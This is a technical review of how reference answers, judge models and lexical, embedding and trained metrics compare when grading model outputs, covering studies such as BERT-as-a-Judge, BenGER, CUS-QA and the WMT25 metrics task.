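A weak judge with a reference can beat a strong judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references reached 0.54 and 0.56 on the two groups of questions, while GPT-4o without them reached 0.46 and 0.16. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that judges could accurately grade answers to questions they had got wrong if they saw the reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, judges also showed self-preference, passing their own wrong answers more often than other models', but expert references reduced this gap.

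### When the reference is wrong

A reference seems to help mainly by being correct, and who wrote it matters less. For the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues used its answers as references for all five judges. Overall kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with expert-written references and 0.46 with no reference. Checking a model's answer therefore gave about two thirds of the benefit of writing one, though the margins of error are about 0.07.

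They also edited the expert references so that each contained a mistake that changed the final answer. Kappa fell to 0.21, well below the kappa with no reference. A judge that always followed these references would mark almost every answer incorrect and get a kappa of about zero, so the judges did not always follow them. When they didn't, it was mostly because of reasoning errors, such as claiming that an answer agreed with the reference when it didn't, but sometimes they noticed the mistake and overruled the reference. Using a reference from a different question did no harm, with a kappa of 0.50.

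Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this overruling in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the reference for a factual question with another name or term, and wrote one candidate that matched the original and one that matched the replacement. The judge was supposed to accept whichever candidate matched the reference in its prompt. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every candidate. Most judges' errors were rejections of candidates that matched the new reference. The accuracy loss almost disappeared when the judge already believed the replacement, so the judges could follow the procedure but put their own knowledge first.

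Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in more capable models. Larger models within a family still have it, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in their eight main comparisons. Reasoning also seems to help. Qwen3-30B dropped from 98.6% to 49.3% on the science questions, while its reasoning version dropped only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

Whether a judge should overrule a reference depends on how good the references are. If the right answer has changed since the judge was trained, the judge should follow the reference. But if more than a third of the references are faulty, as with GPT-4's for MT-Bench, a judge that always follows them will mark many correct answers wrong. In translation, too, even professional references can be poor.

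### Generous judges

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested the judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference and where it appeared. In all three languages tested, judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset with human labels, these changes generally brought the judges' verdicts closer to people's. Kranti and Vajjala therefore recommend grading a sample with references before trusting a judge without them.

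Ratings on a scale show a similar pattern. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their scores for single answers bunched near the top of the scale. It attributes this to most answers looking good in isolation.

Current models still need the reference when they have no other way to get the answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about research on perovskite solar cells, with correct answers computed from the data. Only about a fifth of the graded answers were right.

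| Judge | Answer key in prompt | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
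| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without the key, Qwen3-8B accepted so many wrong answers that its estimate of accuracy would have been three times the true figure. Opus 5.5, by contrast, was more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. Its estimate of overall accuracy was nearly right, but only because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out.

Giving Qwen3-8B the key raised kappa by 0.51, and replacing Qwen3-8B with Opus 5.5 raised it by 0.45, so the figures don't support the paper's claim that withholding the key matters far more than the differences between models. The questions also favour the reference, since even an expert couldn't state a statistic about a body of research without looking at the data. Changing the model would presumably matter more on questions that a strong judge can answer without the key.

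### Long reports and summaries

The experiments so far used questions with one right answer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens, and compared their judgements with those of experts. They gave the judges a rubric (a list of grading criteria), a reference, both or neither. The references included answers, expert-written reports and other supporting evidence. The table averages the paper's accuracy figures over eight judges, which came from seven models because one was tested both with and without reasoning. It leaves out creative writing, which had no suitable references.

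| What the judge assessed | Neither | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a long piece of reasoning reached the right answer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Research reports in plain text | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Research reports with their original layout | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Insight of medical reviews | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
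| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About three quarters of the average gain from references comes from the first row, where the judge only has to check a final answer. Over the other five rows, the reference raised accuracy from 0.52 to 0.54. For plain-text research reports, a rubric helped twice as much as a reference, perhaps because it showed the judge what the experts were looking for. With both a rubric and a reference, the judge averaged 0.58, slightly below its average with the reference alone. This may be partly because some prompts exceeded the judge's input limit, and Chen and colleagues counted those failures as errors.

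One example shows what the judges missed. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly general software instructions, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Showing the judge another good report might not have helped, since a judge that rewards coverage could find plenty of overlap between the two.

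In summarisation, a reference can do harm. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. With a correct reference summary but no article, balanced accuracy was 0.55, no better than the 0.57 from the candidate summary alone. Giving judges the article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to a real error, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. The judges may have objected to statements that were in the article but not in the reference summary. On single-answer questions, however, they found that a reference helped.

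A better judge can't make up for leaving out the article. Across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, the best one without the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.59, while the worst one with it had 0.78.

### Local facts: where shared words go a long way

If much of a judge's accuracy comes from the reference, a very simple program that uses the reference might be good enough. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected questions about facts well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but hardly anywhere else. Most of the reference answers are short phrases, often names. Two annotators marked the models' answers as correct or not. The table gives correlations with their verdicts on the text questions, first for ranking the models and then for single answers.

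| Scorer | Ranking of models (Spearman) | Single answers (point-biserial) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | – |
| BLEURT | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| M-Prometheus, a judge trained for many languages | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.95 | 0.79 |

(The point-biserial correlation is just Pearson's $r$ when one of the two variables is a yes-or-no label.)

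Libovický and colleagues write that the string-overlap metrics correlate above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness, but in their table only chrF exceeds that figure. They attribute the good results to the many names in the answers, since a correct answer usually has to contain the name. chrF may do best of these metrics because a different case ending on a Czech or Ukrainian name changes only a few of the characters it compares.

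They also point out that BERTScore did worse than simpler metrics, but the evidence for this from the text questions is very weak. The figures are averages over six rankings, apparently of only five models each. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of five lowers Spearman's correlation by 0.1, so the difference between ROUGE-L and BERTScore amounts to one such swap in one of the six rankings. The gap was larger on questions about photographs, where BERTScore's correlation was −0.27, compared with 0.76 for ROUGE-L and 1.00 for the Llama judge, though again with few models.

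The judge's advantage is clearer on single answers, at 0.79 compared with 0.59 for chrF. On the text questions, the Llama judge's kappa with people is about 0.80, calculated from the averaged counts of its right and wrong verdicts. This is not far below the 0.87 between the two annotators. Llama was also one of the models being graded, but its errors as a judge were fairly balanced between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

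### Law exams: long answers built from set phrases

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, found that lexical metrics tracked human grades on German law exams quite well, even though long legal arguments seem much less suited to word counting. They chose three solutions to each of 15 cases, one written by a person alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers graded every solution without knowing its origin. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received an expert's reference solution and a detailed rubric, while the metrics received only the reference.

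| Scorer | All available solutions | The 15 model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.76 (45 solutions) | 0.64 |
| METEOR (lexical) | 0.72 (45) | 0.78 |
| BLEU (lexical) | 0.70 (45) | 0.70 |
| ROUGE (lexical) | 0.68 (45) | 0.68 |
| MoverScore (word vectors) | 0.85 (22) | 0.85 |
| BERTScore (word vectors) | – | 0.59 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.32 (22) | −0.01 |

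These are Pearson correlations with the reviewers' average grade. Nagl and colleagues attribute the lexical metrics' success to how German lawyers learn to write. A solution states the rule, defines its conditions, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. Good solutions also cite the same statutes in similar wording.

The weak result in the last row seems to come from reducing a long solution to a single vector, not from using embeddings on legal text, since MoverScore also uses embeddings and has the highest correlation in the table. All the solutions to a case discuss the same facts and the same area of law, so their vectors are similar whether or not the argument is sound. On average, the similarity to the reference was 0.78 for Llama 4 Maverick's solutions and 0.79 for GPT-5.4's, although the judge gave them 38 and 67 points out of 100.

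METEOR was ahead of the judge on the model-written solutions, but 15 texts are too few to tell which is better. The 95% interval around the judge's 0.64 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The solutions were also easy to rank because their quality varied so much, with average human grades from 20 points for Llama 4 to 78 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Length also helped METEOR, since a longer text tends to share more words with the reference, and GPT-5.4 wrote about 2,200 words per case while Llama 4 wrote about 700. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the lexical correlations became weaker but did not disappear.

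Both METEOR and the judge correlate with the reviewers' grades about as well as another human reviewer would. The average of the three reviewers had a reliability of 0.84, which implies a correlation of about 0.64 between single reviewers and about 0.73 between a fourth reviewer and the average of the other three. To pass a stricter test, the judge had to come as close to the other reviewers' grades as a given reviewer did, within a small margin. It passed for three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and for none on model-written ones.

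The lexical metrics' success doesn't extend to all legal questions. Nagl and colleagues had no human grades for 531 short questions about legal principles, but on these the lexical metrics correlated with the judge at only 0.13 to 0.33. Many of these questions require a yes-or-no decision, and an answer can use all the right terms and still give the wrong decision.

### The reference or the reader

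Comparing scorers that have the same reference shows how much the choice of scorer matters. With the answer key, Opus 5.5's kappa was 0.36 higher than Qwen3-8B's on the solar-cell questions. In CUS-QA, the best judge's correlation on single answers was 0.20 higher than chrF's, and in BenGER the judge was only 0.04 ahead of METEOR. The measures differ, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a more capable scorer helps most when an answer needs careful checking against the reference, and least when good answers tend to repeat the reference's wording.

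Some of the agreement may also come from people having read the reference. The annotators for *No Free Labels* and CUS-QA saw the reference while marking answers, and BenGER's reviewers used a rubric based on the reference solution. An answer can then look worse to both the person and the scorer because it differs from the reference. This hardly matters for a lease calculation, where a different result is wrong. In law, another line of argument may be defensible, so this effect could make any reference-based scorer look better than it is. HREF's annotators did not see the reference, which may be one reason why adding it helped the judge so little.

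Control texts can help show what a scorer is responding to. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, submits three for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The last two test the scorer without any human grades. A scorer that gives good marks to the solution for the wrong case is rewarding legal style, and one that gives good marks to the repeated facts is rewarding shared vocabulary.

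## Benchmark answers: the BERT-as-a-Judge experiment

A cheap scorer should be enough for benchmarks with an answer key, because it only has to find a model's final answer and compare it with the reference. Developers mostly do this by pattern matching. They tell the model to finish with a line such as "Final answer: B", and a short program extracts whatever follows the colon. But the program can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model wrote it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a small encoder on a large LLM's verdicts, hoping to match an LLM judge's accuracy at a fraction of the cost.

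### What pattern matching gets wrong

BERT-as-a-Judge collected answers from 36 open-weight models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests, such as MMLU and GPQA. Four, including SQuAD-v2 and DROP, ask for a short answer from a passage supplied with the question, which the paper calls context extraction. The other five are mathematics sets, from school word problems to the AIME competition. The models could reason first but had to end with "Final answer:" and their answer. A program then compared this answer with the reference, using exact matching for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for context extraction and a checker called Math-Verify for mathematics.

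Sometimes the program found no final answer. This happened on 92% of Llama 3 70B's answers to the MATH benchmark and made the model's measured accuracy there 73 points too low. More often, the program found the answer but failed to match it to the reference answer. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B nearly always followed the format, but failed matches lowered its measured accuracy by 23 points, and it dropped about 18 places among the 36 models.

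Wordy answers caused most of the scoring errors on questions about passages. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29, which is below the pass mark of 0.5. The Gemma-3 models with 4 billion parameters or more made almost no formatting errors on these benchmarks, but the program still underestimated their accuracy by 28 to 31 points.

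A better program would avoid some of these errors. In one example from the paper, the model put the correct answer, 45, in a typeset box, and the program failed to match it with the reference. Any comparison with pattern matching therefore depends partly on how carefully someone wrote the patterns.

Forcing the models into a stricter format is not a good solution, because it makes them worse at the task. When they had to reply with only the final answer, their average accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 74% to 43%. For multiple-choice questions, one can skip the written answer and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, but this lowered accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 40%.

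### Training an encoder on an LLM's verdicts

BERT-as-a-Judge is a cross-encoder whose input includes the question as well as the candidate and the reference. It starts from EuroBERT, a pretrained network whose smallest version has 210 million parameters and which can read up to 8,192 tokens. The network computes a number $z$ for each triplet of texts and turns it into a probability that the candidate is correct:

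$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the label $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training reduces the loss

$$-\big[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

This loss is large when the network is confident and wrong. In use, a candidate passes if $p$ is above 0.5.

The model card for artefactory's *BERTJudge* gives an example of what the network must learn. Two candidate answers to a question about the capital of France contain the same hesitation between Paris and London, and differ only in the city given as the final answer. The network must mark only the one that ends up with Paris as correct, even though the other differs from it by a single word.

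The labels came from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large LLM from NVIDIA. It received the same three texts and judged whether the candidate's final answer meant the same as the reference, ignoring the reasoning before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built about a million labelled triplets from the seven benchmarks with a separate training set. One training pass over them took about 20 GPU hours, excluding the compute used to generate the answers and label them with Nemotron. Anyone who downloads the trained encoder can skip all of these steps.

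Eleven people also labelled a sample of the answers, and 97.5% of their 3,212 labels matched Nemotron's. About a third of the 80 disagreements were over answers that one could reasonably judge either way. Another 22% came from Nemotron's errors on long answers with several intermediate results. People simply misread the answer in 19% of the disagreements, and Nemotron did in 17%, so the human labels contain errors too.

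### Results on 15 benchmarks

The table gives the percentage of Nemotron's labels that each scorer reproduced, averaged over the 36 models. All the answers are to test questions, even for benchmarks that also supplied training data. The Qwen-3 14B and Gemma-3 12B judges were given the reference and answered "True" or "False" without reasoning first. The "tuned" Qwen-3 0.6B is a generative model trained on the same data as the encoder.

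| Benchmark | Encoder trained on it | Pattern matching | BLEURT-large | Qwen-3 0.6B, tuned | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | yes | 89.0 | 23.8 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| ARC-Easy | yes | 88.2 | 15.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| MMLU | yes | 88.1 | 38.0 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| GPQA | no | 68.0 | 68.1 | 82.0 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
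| MMLU-Pro | no | 88.7 | 55.5 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| TruthfulQA | no | 92.5 | 48.4 | 94.8 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 75.6 | 29.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD-v2 | yes | 72.3 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| CoQA | no | 67.0 | 23.5 | 89.8 | 80.9 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| DROP | no | 77.0 | 39.8 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| GSM8K | yes | 94.4 | 26.4 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
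| MATH | yes | 73.3 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| AIME 2024 | no | 87.7 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| AIME 2025 | no | 91.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| ASDiv | no | 89.2 | 18.4 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 95.1 |

The encoder beat pattern matching on every benchmark and came close to judges about 60 times its size. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say that it matches or surpasses those judges. It seems fair to say it matches them, but whether it surpasses them depends largely on whether it trained on the benchmark. On the seven benchmarks it trained on, it averaged 95.7%, ahead of Gemma at 94.4% and Qwen-3 14B at 93.8%. On the other eight, it averaged 92.8%, slightly behind Gemma at 93.7% and Qwen at 92.9%.

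Passage benchmarks account for most of this shift. The encoder led Gemma by 4.7 points on average on HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2, which were in its training data, but trailed by 3 points on CoQA and DROP, which were not. On the other five benchmarks in its training data, both averaged 98.0%. Scoring passage answers probably depends more on convention, such as how much of a phrase is enough. SQuAD-v2 also has questions that the passage does not answer, which require a convention for what counts as correct. An encoder trained on Nemotron's verdicts can learn Nemotron's conventions, while Qwen and Gemma have only the prompt to guide them.

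The training seems to matter more than the type of network. Training raised Qwen-3 0.6B's agreement with the MMLU labels from 50% to 94%. The encoder, with a third of the parameters, beat the trained Qwen on GPQA by 93.5% to 82.0%. But the trained Qwen was ahead on CoQA, DROP and ASDiv, even though it had the same computing budget for training and so presumably saw fewer examples.

### BLEURT and the 0.5 threshold

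BLEURT, the cross-encoder trained on ratings of translations, appears to do very poorly because it must have scored almost every answer below 0.5, which the experiment counted as wrong. On ARC-Easy, the 36 models answered 84.9% of the questions correctly on average, and BLEURT's accuracy was 15.1%, exactly the share of wrong answers. Its accuracy was within half a point of that share on all 15 benchmarks.

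These versions of BLEURT were not designed for a threshold of 0.5. According to a copy of their documentation, *bleurt zh*, the scores approximate human ratings that the developers standardised for each rater. They do not run from 0 to 1, and are meant to be compared with each other rather than interpreted as absolute values. A score of 0.5 would be roughly half a standard deviation above an average translation, which does not indicate whether a benchmark answer is correct. Lowering the threshold until every answer passed would raise BLEURT's accuracy on ARC-Easy to 84.9%, but it would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

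A fairer test would set the threshold using some labelled answers, or measure how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. BLEURT would probably still do badly. If the reference is "45" and the candidate is a page of working, the two texts are dissimilar whether or not the last number is right. These versions also read at most 512 tokens, while the candidates ran to as many as 2,048 with the final answer at the end, so BLEURT may often have missed the answer. It was also trained on human ratings of meaning that, as Sellam and colleagues note, were closely tied to how fluent the text was, and a wrong answer can be fluent.

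With BERTScore, the same threshold of 0.5 would cause the opposite error, accepting a wrong answer. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests models on Greek school exams, reports a completely wrong mathematics answer that BERTScore scored 0.70 and an LLM judge scored 0.

The cut-off may also explain the poor results of JudgeLM, a family of LLMs trained to grade answers from 1 to 10. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted any score above 5 as "correct". On every passage and mathematics benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM was within 3 points of BLEURT, so it apparently also rejected nearly every answer. The largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, reached only 67% on MMLU and 42% on HotpotQA.

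BERT-as-a-Judge doesn't have this problem, because its training puts the boundary between right and wrong at 0.5. Its accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds. The raw probabilities are a little overconfident, but dividing $z$ by 1.75 makes them match the actual share of correct answers almost perfectly. For $z=2$, this lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.76. The division changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, since $z$ keeps its sign.

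### What the encoder needs

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also varied the training data and the input. The table gives average accuracy by type of benchmark, in per cent.

| Scorer | Multiple choice | Passages | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| Pattern matching, with the encoder if no final answer is found | 90.5 | 75.2 | 89.9 |
| Encoder | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |
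| Encoder trained and used without the question | 97.3 | 84.2 | 93.9 |
| Encoder trained on answers in any format | 97.4 | 85.8 | 93.7 |

Leaving out the question lowered performance by 5 points on passages and had almost no effect elsewhere. The scorer can compare the chosen option with the key on a multiple-choice test, but for a passage it may need the question and its text to decide whether two different phrases mean the same thing. The encoder was as good on multiple choice and mathematics with 100,000 training examples (about two hours of training) as with a million, but it improved on passages with more data.

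Calling the encoder only when pattern matching finds no final answer saves computation but improves accuracy little. Most of the program's errors come from answers it finds but fails to match to the reference, and these never reach the encoder. The encoder takes so little computation that there is little reason not to run it on every response.

The format of the training answers matters more. An encoder trained on answers that end in "Final answer:" scored 84.3% on free-form passage answers, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form answers. Artefactory recommends the encoder trained on free-form answers, which seems right for most users because they can't count on every model following a format.

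Leaving some models' answers out of the training data usually lowered accuracy on those models by less than a point, and by 3 points at worst. After training only on English, the encoder scored between 95.8% and 97.9% on a translated MMLU in twelve languages, about the same as the two large judges. But multiple choice is the easiest format here, so this is weak evidence of how well the encoder judges free-form answers in other languages.

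The researchers also let the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 judges reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning didn't make them more accurate, and increasing model size beyond about 10 billion parameters helped little. Lee and colleagues had found that reasoning helped when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Benchmark references are mostly correct and short, so there may be little to reason about.

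The encoder takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on the processor of an Apple M1 computer, without a separate graphics card. At that speed, 10,000 answers would take about 33 minutes. Long texts probably take much longer. BLEURT-base, a smaller network, took 0.12 seconds per pair on a laptop with a 128-token limit and 0.73 seconds with a 512-token limit.

### Errors concentrated in a few models

An average over 36 models can hide large errors on some of them. The three Ministral-3 models rarely produced a readable final answer on AIME, probably because they reached the 2,048-token limit. The encoder agreed with Nemotron's label on 115 of their 180 answers to the two years' problems (64%), compared with an average of about 91% on AIME over all models. Pattern matching, which marks any answer without a final line as wrong, also agreed on 115.

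On GPQA, the encoder scored 78% on OLMo-3 32B's answers but 93.5% on average. Half of OLMo's responses also lacked a readable final answer. The encoder's errors can distort rankings because they affect one model much more than its competitors. Before relying on the encoder to judge models that reason at length, a developer should give those models enough tokens to finish and should check a sample of the encoder's verdicts.

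### Agreement with Nemotron and with people

All the accuracy figures measure agreement with Nemotron, which also labelled the encoder's training data. The encoder may therefore get credit for copying Nemotron's mistakes, while Qwen and Gemma lose marks for avoiding them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate accuracy against human labels, $A_H$, from accuracy against Nemotron's labels, $A_S$, and the agreement between Nemotron and people, $\rho$:

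$$A_H=A_S\,\rho+(1-A_S)(1-\rho)$$

The first term covers answers where the encoder, Nemotron and the person all agree. The second covers answers where the encoder and the person both disagree with Nemotron, and so agree with each other, since there are only two labels. The formula assumes that the encoder is equally likely to disagree with Nemotron whether or not Nemotron agrees with the person, which is a strange assumption because the encoder was trained to imitate Nemotron.

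To drop the assumption, let $d$ be the share of Nemotron's disagreements with people in which the scorer sides with the people. Then

$$A_H=A_S-(1-\rho)(1-2d)$$

On SQuAD-v2, $\rho$ is 0.971 and the encoder's $A_S$ is 0.893. If the encoder copies Nemotron every time Nemotron disagrees with people, $d$ is 0 and the encoder's human accuracy is 86.4%. Qwen-3 14B has an $A_S$ of 0.811, and its human accuracy is at most 84.0%, when $d=1$. If we take $\rho$ at face value, the encoder therefore stays ahead even under the least favourable assumptions, although its lead could shrink from 8 points to 2. On MMLU, people and Nemotron disagree on 3.6% of answers, so the 0.1-point difference between the encoder and Qwen doesn't show which is better.

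In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on a more open-ended task. They asked models for step-by-step instructions, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker, and checked the steps for any failure serious enough to prevent success. Each request came with a reference procedure from the web. They trained Qwen-3 8B, a generative model, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts, then compared both models' verdicts with the majority verdict of three people on 200 procedures.

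| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Trained judge and GPT-5 | 90.5% |
| Trained judge and the human majority | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 and the human majority | 83.0% |
| One person and the other annotators | 84.7–88.5% |

Measuring the trained judge only against GPT-5 would have overstated its agreement with people by 10 points. Because each of the 200 procedures had only two possible labels, we can also calculate how many of GPT-5's errors it repeated. GPT-5 disagreed with the majority on 34 procedures. The trained judge repeated 27 of these verdicts, corrected the other 7 and added 12 errors of its own. It therefore corrected 21% of GPT-5's errors, about twice its overall rate of disagreement with GPT-5, presumably because many of the 34 were borderline cases. The formula's assumption was thus too pessimistic here. It predicted 76.7% agreement with people, but the actual figure was 80.5%.

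The teacher's own accuracy was a bigger problem. A small judge can be very good when it is trained on verdicts that match people's 97.5% of the time. But on instructions, GPT-5's verdicts matched people's only 83% of the time, and the judge trained to imitate it was only slightly less accurate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested mainly English benchmarks with verifiable answers, and left summaries, translation, code and instruction following to future work. Training an encoder for those tasks would be just as cheap, but reliable labels would be much harder to get.

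## Translation: why the 2025 and 2026 shared tasks gave different answers

Most open-ended tasks lack reliable human labels, but translation has many public ones. WMT, the machine translation conference, holds a yearly contest between translation systems, and people rate the output. In a companion contest, known as a shared task, automatic scorers try to predict those ratings. In 2025, LLM judges were best at ranking whole translation systems, while lexical and embedding metrics were best at scoring single translations. In 2026, judges led at both. Between the two contests, the judges had improved and the test had changed.

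### The ratings and the scorers

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately difficult test that covered 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts, and a program selected the ones it predicted would be hard to translate. Each segment, the unit that people and scorers rate, was a long paragraph instead of a single sentence as in earlier years. The scorers received references, written from scratch by professional translators, for 14 of the pairs. English–Italian had none by design, and the English–Maasai references were not ready in time.

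For most language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking the errors in a translation and then setting a slider between 0 and 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". For Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators also label the type of each error. A formula then computes the score, usually subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. To save effort, people rated only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This may have helped lexical metrics slightly, since they can detect only differences in wording.

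The best-known trained metric in the test was COMET-22. It uses XLM-RoBERTa, a network pretrained on many languages, to turn the source, the candidate and the reference into separate vectors $s$, $c$ and $r$, much as a bi-encoder does. It then combines them into one long vector,

$$x=[\,c;\;r;\;c\odot s;\;c\odot r;\;|c-s|;\;|c-r|\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small network on top turns $x$ into a score. Its developers trained it mainly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, in which people gave each translation a single number without marking errors. COMETKiwi works without a reference. It reads the source and the candidate together, as a cross-encoder.

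To build MetricX-25, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained Gemma 3, an open-weight LLM, to output a score instead of text. The metric has 12 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as COMET-22, so a trained metric can still need a lot of compute. They trained it on ratings from 2015 to 2023 in two stages, first on standardised single-number ratings, then on a mixture of MQM scores and these ratings rescaled to MQM's range of 0 to 25. Each input specifies which kind of score the model should predict.

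YiSi-1 is an embedding metric. Like BERTScore, it compares the vectors of the candidate's and the reference's words, but it gives rare words more weight.

GEMBA and TASER are LLM judges. The first GEMBA, from 2023, prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with short templates. The 2025 version uses GPT-4.1 mini. TASER uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and its developers entered one version with a reference and one without. The organisers also prompted 12 LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, for an ESA-like score, giving them no reference or examples.

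### The two measures

At system level, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Plain pairwise accuracy only checks whether the scorer and the people prefer the same system, so a coin-flip difference counts as much as a huge one. SPA also compares how certain they are. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value of a one-sided test that $i$ is better than $j$ according to the human scores. It is near 0 if $i$ is clearly better, near 1 if $j$ is clearly better, and around 0.5 if the scores do not separate them. Let $p^m_{ij}$ be the same for the scorer. With $P$ pairs of systems,

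$$\mathrm{SPA}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|\,p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Suppose people clearly prefer system A ($p^h=0.02$) and the scorer also rates A higher, but with weak evidence ($p^m=0.40$). Plain accuracy gives this pair 1, and SPA gives it 0.62. If people instead prefer A very slightly ($p^h=0.45$) and the scorer rates B very slightly higher ($p^m=0.55$), plain accuracy gives the pair 0 and SPA gives it 0.90.

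The segment-level measure is tie-calibrated accuracy, the $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ of Deutsch and colleagues with their tie calibration. It compares only translations of the same source segment and averages over the $S$ segments, with $\varepsilon$ as the largest difference between two of the scorer's values that still counts as a tie:

$$\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}=\max_{\varepsilon\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{acc}_{eq}(s,\varepsilon)$$

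### The 2025 results

The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The last column repeats the system-level test without the translation systems that developers had probably tuned on a metric.

| Scorer | Type | Uses the reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level | System level, without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
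| TASER-Ref | LLM judge | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |
| TASER-No-Ref | LLM judge | no | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.836 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | no | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.819 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding metric | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.789 |
| chrF | lexical metric | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | embedding metric | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.764 |
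| MetricX-25-Ref | trained metric | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.749 |
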